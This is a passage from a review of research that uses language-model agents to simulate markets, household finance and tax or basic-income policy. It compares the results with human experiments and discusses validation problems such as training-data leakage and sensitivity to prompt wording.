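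The models differed greatly around this average. Llama 3.1 70B was typically 10.7 units away from 14 and GPT-4o Mini 10.3, while six of the 14 models stayed within one unit. DeepSeek V3 hardly deviated from 14, and the portfolios of its 20 traders never differed in value, as one would expect if they hardly traded. Across all markets, traders exchanged more shares when their forecasts differed more.

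Other details resemble human markets more closely. When traders bid for more shares than others offered, the price tended to rise in the next round, as Smith and colleagues had found with people. The traders also expected recent price rises to continue. After a 10 percent rise in one round, their forecast of the total rise over the next ten rounds went up by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although the share's value never changed.

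The traders wrote down their plans and insights in every round, and Ouyang and Sui used DeepSeek to score these notes for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the traders wrote more about following the trend and about buying overpriced shares to resell them. Many had apparently noticed the bubble and were trying to profit from it.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Even the largest average error in Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets was about half the human error that Henning and colleagues measured. Language models can produce bubbles in this market, but so far those bubbles have been smaller than the ones human traders produce.

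### A market that rewards good forecasts

The other study from April 2026 found bubbles as large as those of people, in a different kind of market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment that the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues had published in 2008. Six participants act as advisers to pension funds. They don't trade, but each of them forecasts the price in every one of 50 rounds, and the program sets the price from the average forecast:

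price now = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 comes from the 5 percent interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, but they don't see the equation. They earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.10, so a shared mistake nearly comes true. A price above 60 can be consistent with perfect foresight, as long as the excess over 60 grows by 5 percent per round. For example, at a price of 160, the excess is 100 and must grow to 105 in the next round. If everyone correctly expects that next price of 165, the current price is 168/1.05, or 160. If the excess grows faster than 5 percent per round, that indicates speculation.

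Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues ran this market with 15 language models, using six copies of one model at a time. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. The program rejects forecasts above 1,000, but participants learn of this limit only when they try to exceed it. The table shows results for humans and eight models.

| | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
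|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | – | – |

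Qwen3-14B behaved most like people overall. In 19 of its 20 markets, the price rose faster than perfect foresight allows, as it did in four of the five human bubbles. But Qwen's bubbles grew in less than half the time and took much longer to collapse. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in every round. Most of the models that produced no bubbles were neither human-like nor rational, because their forecasts were biased even though the price stayed fairly close to 60.

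According to Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, an earlier study by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) used markets of this type to test two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It compared markets in which higher forecasts raise the price with markets in which they lower it, as in farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more and so push the price down. The models behaved differently in the two kinds of market, and their forecasts were not fully rational in the economist's sense. The models also varied less than people do, as was the case with simulated households.

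The models may have seen the original experiment in training, because it has been in print since 2008. When given the experiment's instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash named the original paper. None of them correctly stated how high the bubbles had gone, and most put the peak between 100 and 300. Qwen3-14B's answers showed no familiarity with the experiment, so its resemblance to human traders is more convincing than o3's.

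### What explains the different results

Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because two models took part in both auctions. GPT-4o was typically 0.9 units away from 14 in Henning and colleagues' markets and 5.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.7 and 4.3.

Newer versions of a model don't always behave more rationally. Llama 3.3 70B stayed within about 0.2 units of 14, much closer than Llama 3.1 70B, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the forecasting market, bubbles were most common among models of middling ability. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues suggest that weaker models don't extrapolate well enough to start a bubble, while the strongest work out that the share is worth 60.

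An experiment with Qwen3-14B, which can be run with or without written reasoning before its answers, supports the first half of this explanation. All 20 markets with reasoning had a bubble, and none of the 40 without it did. With reasoning still off, the researchers added a sentence encouraging the model to consider curved trends, such as exponential growth, and bubbles appeared in 52 percent of another 40 markets. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are already a generation old, so it is not yet known how today's best models behave in these markets.

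The rules of the market matter as well, and a model that prices sensibly in one kind of market may not do so in another. In the auction, a trader can profit by selling an overpriced share, and everyone knows that the share will fetch 14 at the end. The forecasting market has no final buyback, and an adviser who keeps forecasting 60 while the price is 300 earns nothing. GPT-4o Mini had the second-largest errors of the 14 models in Ouyang and Sui's auction but produced no bubble in the forecasting market, even though these rules would seem to make bubbles more likely there.

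The two auctions had almost the same rules, so different rules can't explain the gap between them. The prompts differed more, and surprisingly, the more explicit one went with the larger errors. Ouyang and Sui's prompt describes the trader as rational and states that the share is worth exactly 14 at all times, whereas Henning and colleagues' prompt leaves the model to calculate the value, although it repeatedly warns that the share will convert to 14 at the end.

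Another detail of the prompt may be responsible. For example, Ouyang and Sui's prompt lists prices from only the last three rounds, which could make a recent trend stand out. Chance may also have played a part, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. To find the cause, someone would have to run GPT-4o in both versions and change one detail at a time.

The gap also appears when all the traders are copies of one model, so mixing models doesn't explain it either. But mixing does make the outcome harder to predict. In Ouyang and Sui's paired markets, adding a more rational model often reduced the errors, but sometimes they were as large as those of the more bubble-prone model alone. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues put six models into one forecasting market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, but 52 percent of the mixed markets had a bubble.

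This can happen because the more rational models change their behaviour. The price rose well above 657, which is about the highest it could have reached if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60 while the other four forecast the limit of 1,000. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini 3 Flash began at 60, then started to predict what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per round, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and its presence made the bubbles rise and collapse faster. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and earned only 320 points, and the bubbles grew more slowly. Following a trend can be sensible when everyone else does, so the traders in a bubble aren't necessarily all irrational.

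### Selling winners and avoiding losses

Individual biases are easier to measure than bubbles. One is the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell stocks that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Researchers measure it by dividing the proportion of winning stocks that investors sell by the proportion of losing stocks that they sell. A ratio of 1 means no preference. An investor who sells 16 percent of their winners and 10 percent of their losers has a ratio of 1.6, which is about average for people.

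Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. People give losses about 2.25 times as much weight, so, roughly, they accept a coin toss that could lose them $100 only if it could win them at least $225.

In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma used invented financial scenarios to measure the disposition effect and loss aversion in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Disposition ratios ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 and loss aversion from 1.12 to 1.90. Yee and Sharma concluded that language models are less biased than people on most measures. *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports the experiments in more detail and suggests that the models are less biased because text about investing usually presents these biases as mistakes to avoid.

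That conclusion fits the loss-aversion results, but not the disposition ratios. A ratio of 1 is neutral, so 0.21 means that the model sold its losers almost five times as readily as its winners, whereas people tend to sell their winners more readily. The models may have learned the standard advice to cut one's losses and applied it too widely. They were also more overconfident than people. When people are asked for a range that should contain the right answer 80 percent of the time, their ranges contain it about 65 percent of the time. The models' ranges contained it less than 50 percent of the time, even with a profile that described a rational investor.

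Ouyang and Sui found a small disposition effect in the same direction as in humans. Their traders were about 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid, or about 2 to 3 points after adjusting for the traders' forecasts. Part of this effect may not be a bias, because the traders received their first four shares for free and Ouyang and Sui set the purchase price of those shares at 14. Until a trader bought more, a "gain" therefore meant only that the share was overpriced, which is a good reason to sell.

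### Biases supplied by the prompt

Yee and Koh also gave the models profiles that described a bias. Loss aversion rose from 1.12 to 3.00, well above the human level, when the profile described an investor who focuses on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful. A profile that valued the wisdom of the crowd raised the rate of following others from 61 to 90 percent, compared with about 70 percent among people. But no profile raised the disposition ratio above 0.21, still far below the human-like range above 1.

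A modeller who tells a language model that losses are painful has assumed loss aversion, just as an economist does by putting a loss aversion of 2.25 into an equation. If the simulated investor then turns down risky bets, this shows that the language model can follow the description, but not why real investors turn them down.

Yee and Koh themselves turned one of these descriptions back into an equation. They told the models that trends tend to persist, and measured how strongly the models then projected recent returns into the future. The result was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for people. They put this number into a market in which half of the traders follow a fixed rule:

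forecast = current value + 0.88 × latest change in value

The simulated market had momentum, meaning that price rises tended to follow earlier rises. The correlation between returns a few months apart was 0.18, compared with 0.14 in American share prices. But no language model made decisions in this market, and the momentum came from the rule. With the human figure of 0.60, the correlation was 0.12, closer to the American figure.

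Prompting traders to have a bias can be more informative when it leads to a result that the prompt doesn't describe. Ouyang and Sui added instructions that strengthened or weakened each of their 20 kinds of reasoning. Encouraging traders to ride the bubble, unsurprisingly, appears to have raised the average price from 17.0 to 22.0. Strengthening loss aversion instead appears to have lowered it to 14.1, almost exactly the fundamental value. The second result is more interesting because loss aversion is a trait of a single trader, while the price depends on all of them. Even so, a modeller could run the same experiment with fixed rules.

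As with risk aversion earlier, small adjustments are hard to make through a prompt. *Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) simulated the Australian government bond market, in which dealers trade directly with clients. In the version with fixed rules, an average of 20 percent of clients were available to trade at any time, and the dealers survived for an average of 1,136 of a possible 1,500 steps. In another version, GPT-4o mini decided whether each client wanted to trade. When the prompt included language about being slightly averse to trading, every client refused, so trading stopped and the dealers lasted only 27 steps.

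When a prompt about timeliness replaced that language, an average of 22.8 percent of clients were available, close to the original figure. This didn't solve the problem, because the model's answers came in streaks. The share of clients willing to trade swung between 0 and 100 percent over groups of ten decisions, and the dealers survived for only 365 steps. A dealer who meets a long run of refusals can fail even if clients are willing often enough over the year.

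### Do agents switch strategies as the theory predicts?

A prompted trait may also have no effect. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* with two styles of trading. Fundamental traders look at a company's finances, and technical traders look at patterns in its share price. In theories of financial markets, traders' switching between the two styles helps explain booms and crashes, because technical traders amplify price swings and fundamental traders dampen them.

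The simulation had 32 agents who traded five American shares, including Microsoft and Caterpillar, through all of 2024. Every ten trading days, each agent reviewed its results and could change its style. The prompts gave the agents every possible combination of four traits, with half of the agents having each trait. Behavioural finance makes a prediction about each one:

- Loss-averse agents should keep their style after bad results.
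- Agents who follow the crowd should switch to the more popular style.
- Agents who compare their wealth with what they could have earned should switch when the other style has done better.
- Agents who are sensitive to mispricing should switch to the fundamental style when prices move away from value.

Li, Wan and colleagues scored how closely each agent followed each prediction. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen agent with the trait would outscore one without it, which is 50 percent if the trait makes no difference. For loss aversion, that chance was between 76 and 84 percent in all four models they tested (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5-72B and a small version of Gemini 2.5). Following the crowd had a statistically significant effect only in Qwen, and comparing wealth only in GPT-4o-mini. The chance was 68 percent in both cases. Sensitivity to mispricing had no significant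 effect in any model.

The two isolated successes are weak evidence. Each barely reached significance, and with 12 tests of the other three traits, chance would produce at least one such result about half the time. The loss-aversion score is also flawed because it counts any fall in returns. An agent that kept its style after its return slipped from 5 to 3 percent would raise its score without having lost any money.

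When Li, Wan and colleagues replaced the language models with fixed rules from an established market model, all four traits had the predicted effect, with chances between 72 and 93 percent. This was to be expected, since the rules come from the same body of theory as the predictions, but it shows that the test can detect these traits when agents have them. For three of the four traits, then, a sentence in the prompt gave agents a bias less reliably than an equation did. The test compares the agents with theory, not with records of real investors, who might not switch as the theory predicts either. The agents also traded at the real prices of 2024, which their orders couldn't change, so the simulation could not have produced a bubble.

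## What have these economies been used to say about policy?

Researchers have used LLM agents to search for better income-tax rates, steer an economy through a disaster, and test a basic income and a tax on savings interest. None of these experiments predicted a real policy's effect before it was known, and neither did EconAgent's pandemic run or HouseholdBench's rebate tasks, which were done after the events. The experiments can still show how people might respond to a policy, but only if the result comes from the agents' choices and not from a sentence in the prompt or an equation.

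### A language model sets the tax brackets

In *LLM Economist*, a team from Princeton University simulated 100 workers and a tax planner, all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each worker has a fixed skill level, which the researchers drew to match American incomes in 2023, and chooses how many hours to work each week, from 0 to 100. Income before tax is skill times hours. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the program divides the revenue equally among the workers.

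The planner sets tax rates first and the workers respond, an arrangement economists call a Stackelberg game. A planner that raises the top rate will collect more only if high earners don't cut their hours too much. The workers therefore get a tax year of 128 rounds to adjust before the planner can change the rates again. With eight-round tax years, the planner reached 62 percent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 90 percent with 128-round years.

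In one version, the workers have a textbook utility function:

u = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψl^δ

Here x is income after tax and the rebate, and l is hours of work. The number η sets how quickly extra dollars lose value to the worker, and ψ and δ set how much the worker dislikes long hours.

In the other version, workers also have opinions about tax. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The language model judges whether each worker would be satisfied with the tax schedule. If not, the program subtracts a fixed penalty from that worker's utility. The penalty is large enough that a schedule one bracket away from what the worker wants cuts their utility in half.

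The planner tries to maximise the sum of every worker's utility divided by income before tax:

welfare = Σ uᵢ/zᵢ

A worker who earns $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as one who earns $200,000. But workers choose their own incomes, so the planner can improve its score by making them worse off. If a worker's income falls by half and utility falls by a third, that worker's contribution to welfare rises by a third.

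The researchers compared the planner with a standard formula for the best tax rate at a given income, from the economist Emmanuel Saez:

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + ae)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The elasticity e measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of each dollar, and a is larger when few people earn more than that income. If G is 0.25 and a is 2, the best tax rate is 60 percent when e is 0.25 and 43 percent when e is 0.5. The formula is hard to apply because e may change when taxes change.

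With opinionated workers and the seven federal brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent over the actual 2024 rates. It flattened the four lowest brackets and cut the top rate by 5 percentage points. The schedule labelled "Saez" raised welfare by 114 percent, and it also produced higher welfare than the planner's schedule in the version with textbook workers and three brackets. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the planner improved on the Saez solutions.

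The comparison wasn't independent of the planner's schedule either. In the seven-bracket case, the researchers started from that schedule, tried small changes and kept the best result, so the "Saez" schedule could hardly do worse than the planner's. In the three-bracket case, they did use the Saez formula, but estimated the elasticity around the planner's solution. The results therefore show that the planner found a fairly good schedule but missed better ones nearby.

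The 93 percent gain may also have little to do with work or income. If every worker were dissatisfied with the federal rates and satisfied with the new ones, removing the penalty could double welfare even if nobody's hours or income changed. One worker whom the researchers tracked started with utility about 30,000 units lower than it would have been without the penalty, and ended with almost no gap. Much of the gain could therefore come from the new rates matching opinions that a language model wrote into the personas.

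The workers' choice of hours depends less on the language model than it seems. The prompt includes whether the last change in hours raised or lowered utility, and even the conclusion to draw, for example that hours are too low and need to go up. A few lines of ordinary code could follow the same hints, so for textbook workers, the response to taxes comes mostly from the stated utility function.

The planner's search depends more on the model and its prompt. Without the instruction to settle on a schedule that had worked well, welfare fell from 85 to 63 percent of the best attainable level. Running the simulation on GPT-4o instead of Llama raised welfare from 90 to 98 percent of that level.

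The language model also had more influence when workers elected the planner. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. The simulation's equations didn't require this alliance, but it is a textbook danger of majority rule and probably appeared in the model's training data. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of each new tax schedule. The researchers suggest that elections mitigate the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. But Lucas's objection was about predicting how people respond to new rules, and elections don't make the simulated workers' responses more accurate.

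### A planner faces a disaster

The tax planner above works in a stable economy. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Framework for Dynamic Macroeconomic Modeling Using Large Language Models* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests one that has to react to a shock. It extends EconAgent, with 50 households that make monthly decisions and a language model that sets the tax rates and the central bank's inflation target once a year. The model's prompt contains recent economic figures, its own past policies and some textbook principles, including the Laffer curve, the idea that beyond some point, raising tax rates discourages so much work that revenue falls.

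In the eighth year of the simulation, a natural disaster sharply reduced productivity. Output fell, prices rose, unemployment reached 20 percent and a measure of equality dropped below 50 percent. After productivity recovered five years later, unemployment fell to 10 percent, inflation settled around 1 percent and equality rose above 50 percent.

Much of this would happen without a language model. Li and colleagues wrote EconAgent's production equation so that output is proportional to the productivity factor. If that factor halves while households keep working and ordering as before, half the orders go unfilled and the price rises by up to 5 percent in a month. Output recovers automatically when productivity does. The rise in unemployment depends more on the language model, because unemployment there reflects only households' willingness to work.

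It is hard to tell how much the planner helped. Chen and colleagues compared their system with EconAgent, which has no planner, and with several economies that use fixed rules. EconAgent kept equality high just after the disaster, which they say slowed its recovery. The rule-based economies recovered more of their output, but with less equality and inflation swinging between −60 and 60 percent. Which system did best depends on how one weighs output, equality and stable prices. A better test would be to run the same households twice, once with the planner active and once with its policies frozen just before the disaster.

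If the new framework kept EconAgent's interest-rate formula, a planner that followed the textbook and raised the inflation target to help a weak economy would have raised interest rates instead of lowering them. The formula includes the terms π* + a(π − π*), where π is inflation and π* is the target. If a is one half, raising the target from 2 to 4 percent raises the interest rate by 1 percentage point, with inflation and unemployment unchanged. In the usual version of the Taylor rule, a higher target lowers the rate because the central bank tolerates more inflation.

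### A basic income of $1,000 a month

A simulation of a basic income can be checked against a real trial, unlike one of an invented disaster. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a platform that can simulate more than 10,000 people who travel, talk to friends, work and shop. For the basic-income experiment, they based the population on residents of Texas and ran the economy with and without an unconditional payment of $1,000 a month to everyone. The payments began at step 96, and the comparison covered the next 24 steps.

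Consumption rose, and scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell. Piao and colleagues concluded from the similarity to a real trial in Texas that the simulation was realistic. A related paper, *Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025), presents such simulations as a way to pilot costly studies, like a basic-income trial in Kenya that took 12 years and cost $30 million.

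In the American trial, 1,000 low-income people in two states received $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). In August 2024, six months before the first version of *AgentSociety*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that the larger payment had raised household spending by at least $300 a month, or about 32 cents for each dollar of the $950 difference between the groups.

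The rise in simulated consumption is weak evidence of realism. The platform takes its economic behaviour from EconAgent, where the language model chooses what share of its money a household spends. Suppose a household always spends a fifth of its savings and income, and starts receiving an extra $1,000 a month. It spends an extra $200 in the first month, $360 in the second and $931 in the twelfth, because whatever it doesn't spend carries over. Consumption therefore rises even if the payment has no effect on the share the language model chooses. The size of the increase would be a much better test, but Piao and colleagues base their conclusion on its direction.

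The fall in depression does depend on the language model, which fills in each agent's questionnaire. This result agrees less well with the trial. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large but short-lived improvements in stress, and no improvement in mental health after the first year. If each step is a month, as in EconAgent, the simulated comparison lasts two years, so an improvement that persisted to the end would contradict the trial. Piao and colleagues cite only the paper on spending and household finances for both effects.

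The published comparison also leaves out the most disputed question about basic income, whether people work less. It covers only consumption and depression, though the experiment could have tested this because the simulated agents choose how much to work. *Bad News for Universal Basic Income* (Boehm, 2024) reports that people who received the larger payment generally worked less, earned less and had more leisure.

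Even a perfect match with the trial wouldn't show what a universal programme would do. The trial paid 1,000 people, too few to have much effect on a state's prices or taxes. A government that paid everyone would have to raise the money, and the extra demand could push up prices. A simulation could be useful because it can include these effects. But Piao and colleagues describe the policy as an increase in every agent's income, without a tax to pay for it. Their platform doesn't model public spending, unemployment or wage negotiations. Regmi and colleagues point out that EconAgent doesn't conserve money in each transaction, so a modeller who builds on it can add payments without deciding who pays for them.

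### Five models for five levels of education

A single language model tends to give similar answers for similar people, so Hao and Xie used five models in their study of taxes on interest. The models represented groups with different levels of education in urban China. Hao and Xie assigned the models to groups based on how well each model had solved the retirement-saving problem described earlier.

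| Education | Share of population | Model | Answers within 5 percent of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year college or more | 11% | DeepSeek-V3 | 91% |
| Three-year college | 12% | GPT-4o | 56% |
| Senior high school | 24% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% |
| Junior high school | 35% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% |
| Primary school | 18% | Llama 3.1 405B | 4% |

The simulated population had 100 people. Each model received its group's savings and incomes, an interest rate of 48.6 percent over 20 years, and a tax on that interest between 0 and 100 percent. Total saving generally fell as the tax rose. DeepSeek and GPT-4o changed their saving most, Gemini's saving was more stable, and Claude and Llama saved cautiously at every tax rate.

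These results come directly from the language models' answers, not from market equations. The tax doesn't change wages or the interest rate, and nobody receives the revenue. The results can't show that educated people respond more to taxes, because the groups differ in both their finances and the language model used. Giving every model every group's finances would separate the two effects.

Skill at this calculation is also a poor stand-in for education. Llama's plans missed the available budget by an average of 31 percent, usually by leaving money unspent, and few people with only primary schooling would leave that much of their lifetime income unused. Claude's caution may reflect a stereotype. Before adding the tax, Hao and Xie asked for decisions based on gut feeling, and 13 of Claude's 16 explanations mentioned a Chinese tradition of saving. Claude represents 35 percent of the population,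 so this habit can strongly affect the total.

Hao and Xie compared the models with a textbook household, whose response to a tax on interest depends on a parameter σ. The tax makes saving less rewarding, but it also means that people must save more to afford the same retirement. At the usual value of σ = 2, these effects almost cancel out. In the original saving problem, the household's calculated saving rate is 34 percent without the tax and 36 percent when the tax takes all the interest. At σ = 0.5, the household is much more willing to move spending between periods, and the same tax lowers its saving rate from 42 to 27 percent.

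Hao and Xie changed σ from 2 to 0.5 because the benchmark with σ = 2 didn't reproduce the decline in the language models' saving. They suggest that standard economic models might understate how strongly people respond to taxes. But they fitted the benchmark to the language models' answers without any data on how real savers responded to such a tax, so the language models' response could just as easily have been too strong.

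Better models would create another problem for this approach. If all five models solved the saving problem correctly, researchers would have no basis for choosing which one should represent which group.

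## What would show that a simulated economy is right?

A finance ministry that wanted to use one of these simulations to choose a tax would need evidence that the simulation's predictions hold for policies nobody has tried. Most modellers instead check whether the simulation reproduces stylised facts, such as the Phillips curve, and treat a match as a sign of realism.

### Why stylised facts are weak evidence

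How much a passed test should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often wrong models pass it too. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if right) / P(pass if wrong)

Suppose an economist gives a simulation a 20 percent chance of being right, and a right simulation would produce a Phillips curve 95 percent of the time. If 80 percent of wrong simulations would also produce one, seeing the curve raises the chance that the simulation is right to only 23 percent. If 5 percent of wrong simulations would, the chance rises to 83 percent.

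Wrong simulations easily pass the usual tests. Itkin's coin-flipping households reproduced Okun's law, and Lengnick's fixed rules reproduced the Phillips curve. Households can produce a Phillips curve either by working more when prices rise or by changing their spending, so we can't tell from EconAgent's curve which its households did. The difference matters for policy, because a rebate that pushed up prices would raise employment directly only if households work more when prices rise.

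*A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics* (Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum, 2007) described this problem before language-model agents existed. Many combinations of settings can produce the same output, so matching real data doesn't show which combination is right. General facts about an economy are a weak test of any one model and a poor basis for choosing between models. They also may not show the order of events. For example, a correlation between wages and unemployment over 20 years doesn't show whether wages rose because unemployment had fallen.

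Even with detailed data, a modeller can run a simulated economy 1,000 times but has only one real history to compare with the results. If only 3 percent of the runs resemble that history, the model may be wrong, or the real economy may have had an unusual 20 years.

### An old problem for agent-based models

Economists have mostly judged agent-based models by whether they reproduce stylised facts after the event, according to *A Method for Agent-Based Models Validation*. Fagiolo and colleagues discuss three more systematic approaches. In one, indirect calibration, the modeller keeps only the settings that reproduce the chosen facts, but many different settings may do so. In another, the Werker–Brenner approach, the modeller uses data first to choose the settings and then again to test the output, which requires more good data than economists usually have.

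The third approach builds a model around the history of one industry and compares its output with that history. One such model of the computer industry was in practice fitted to a single company, IBM. A model that reproduces IBM's history may still be wrong about what would have happened without IBM. Policy questions also depend on this kind of comparison, since a government wants to know how the economy would differ with and without a tax.

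Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, reported substantial advances in the methods since then. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, say agent-based models have helped explain housing markets, financial crises that spread between institutions, and why turbulent days in share prices cluster. But according to Fernández Salguero, they also stress that the models remain hard to fit and validate.

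Fernández Salguero separates verification, which checks that a program correctly implements its equations, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the world well enough for their purpose. The rule-based simulation of a central planner mentioned earlier shows how a model can pass verification but not validation. It passed all its own audit checks, but the code marked several of them as passed without testing anything. The supposedly new economies in its final test also came largely from the same families as the earlier ones. When a model gets a perfect score, readers should check whether it could have failed.

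### Do language models make the problem worse?

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which LLM agents interact. In 15 of them, the only evidence was subjective, often a judgment by the researchers, paid online workers or another language model about whether the agents seemed believable. About half of the 35 made some objective comparison with outside data, but often compared the wrong thing. For example, a study of how a social network's algorithm affects its users might check whether the simulated posts are written like real ones, when the question depends on who shares what with whom. The equivalent mistake in economics would be to check that households give sensible reasons for their spending when the question is how much of a rebate they spend.

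Larooij and Törnberg give several reasons why language models make it even harder to show that a simulation is right. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer. Models exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group. They can also behave erratically in situations unlike those in their training text, and a new policy may create such a situation.

Older agent-based models could earn trust by being carefully fitted to data or by being simple. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation doesn't fit any particular city, but it is simple enough for a reader to follow how individual moves divide a neighbourhood. Larooij and Törnberg think that simulations with LLM agents are too hard to fit to data and too opaque to be trusted for their simplicity. They see more promise in using these simulations to generate ideas at an early stage.

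The argument about opacity still holds, but the argument about fitting has weakened. Most of the 35 studies simulate social media, games or small communities, and the researchers finished their search in March 2025, before HouseholdBench and most other tests against household surveys. Economists can now measure how far an LLM agent's answers are from those of the person it represents.

Defenders of LLM agents can reply that every alternative also rests on doubtful assumptions about behaviour. Fagiolo and colleagues defended rule-based models this way, writing that mainstream economists often assume perfect rationality and equilibrium without ever testing them against data. These assumptions can be badly wrong, as when a model's representative household barely changes its spending after a windfall.

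This is a good reply to anyone who demands that LLM agents be perfect, but it doesn't show that they are better than the alternatives. Showing that requires testing both on the same data. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, respond to a similar defence, that all empirical methods are sensitive to researchers' choices. They agree, but point out that other fields have developed routine checks for this sensitivity and that simulations with LLM agents need their own.

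### Leakage

A language model may predict the effects of a past shock well because it has read about them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that this makes a model look more accurate than it is when the researcher's test cases are more likely than other cases to be in the training text and the model does better on cases it has seen.

Suppose a simulation misses the rise in unemployment after a shock by 1 percentage point if the language model's training data covers that shock, and by 3 points if it doesn't. If the training data covers a fifth of all the shocks that interest economists, the simulation's average error is 2.6 points. But researchers tend to test famous events, such as the pandemic. If the training data covers 90 percent of those, the average error in the tests is 1.2 points. For a shock that hasn't happened yet, the expected error is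 3 points.

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) test for leakage with events that nobody could have predicted from the prompt. For example, a transcript of a company's call with investors in mid-2019 contains no hint of COVID-19. If a model reads it and lists a pandemic among the company's main risks, the model is probably drawing on text written after the call. They found evidence of leakage both when models predicted companies' risks from such calls and when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

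A date alone may prompt a model to recall what it has read, as in Liu and colleagues' survey test with GPT-3.5. In EconAgent's COVID-19 experiment, the run without the emergency sentence used the same calendar, so the date can't explain the difference between the two runs, though the name of the disease could.

One remedy is to test the model only on events after its training data ends, but the published cutoff date isn't always reliable, as Anesti and colleagues' comparison of GPT models suggests.

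Another remedy is to hide names and dates. Finance researchers have had mixed results from hiding company names, and Sarkar and Vafa also discuss the limits of fixing leakage through prompts. A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before a given year. Researchers have done this for a series of years from 2013 to 2024, but with models of about 1 billion parameters, a quarter the size of the smallest model in HouseholdBench. Retraining a leading model for every year would cost far too much.

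### Prompt wording

Ye and colleagues measured how much a persona's format can matter. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each persona described a strategic player who wants as many points as possible. The researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

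With GPT-5.2, two agents with the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than two with the paragraph. Against a partner that always cooperates, agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible gap, because an agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating with such a partner and 5 by refusing. To within rounding, then, the table made GPT-5.2 refuse in every round and the paragraph made it cooperate in every round.

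The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a researcher who checked the formats with DeepSeek alone would have concluded that they don't matter. Describing the game in moral terms generally increased cooperation. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved most cooperation rates by less than 10 points.

Economic simulations can be as sensitive to prompt wording as two-player games are. Dramatic wording removed the Phillips curve in one of Itkin's experiments, and switching from English to Chinese prompts removed most of the response in the Hong Kong study of household purchases.

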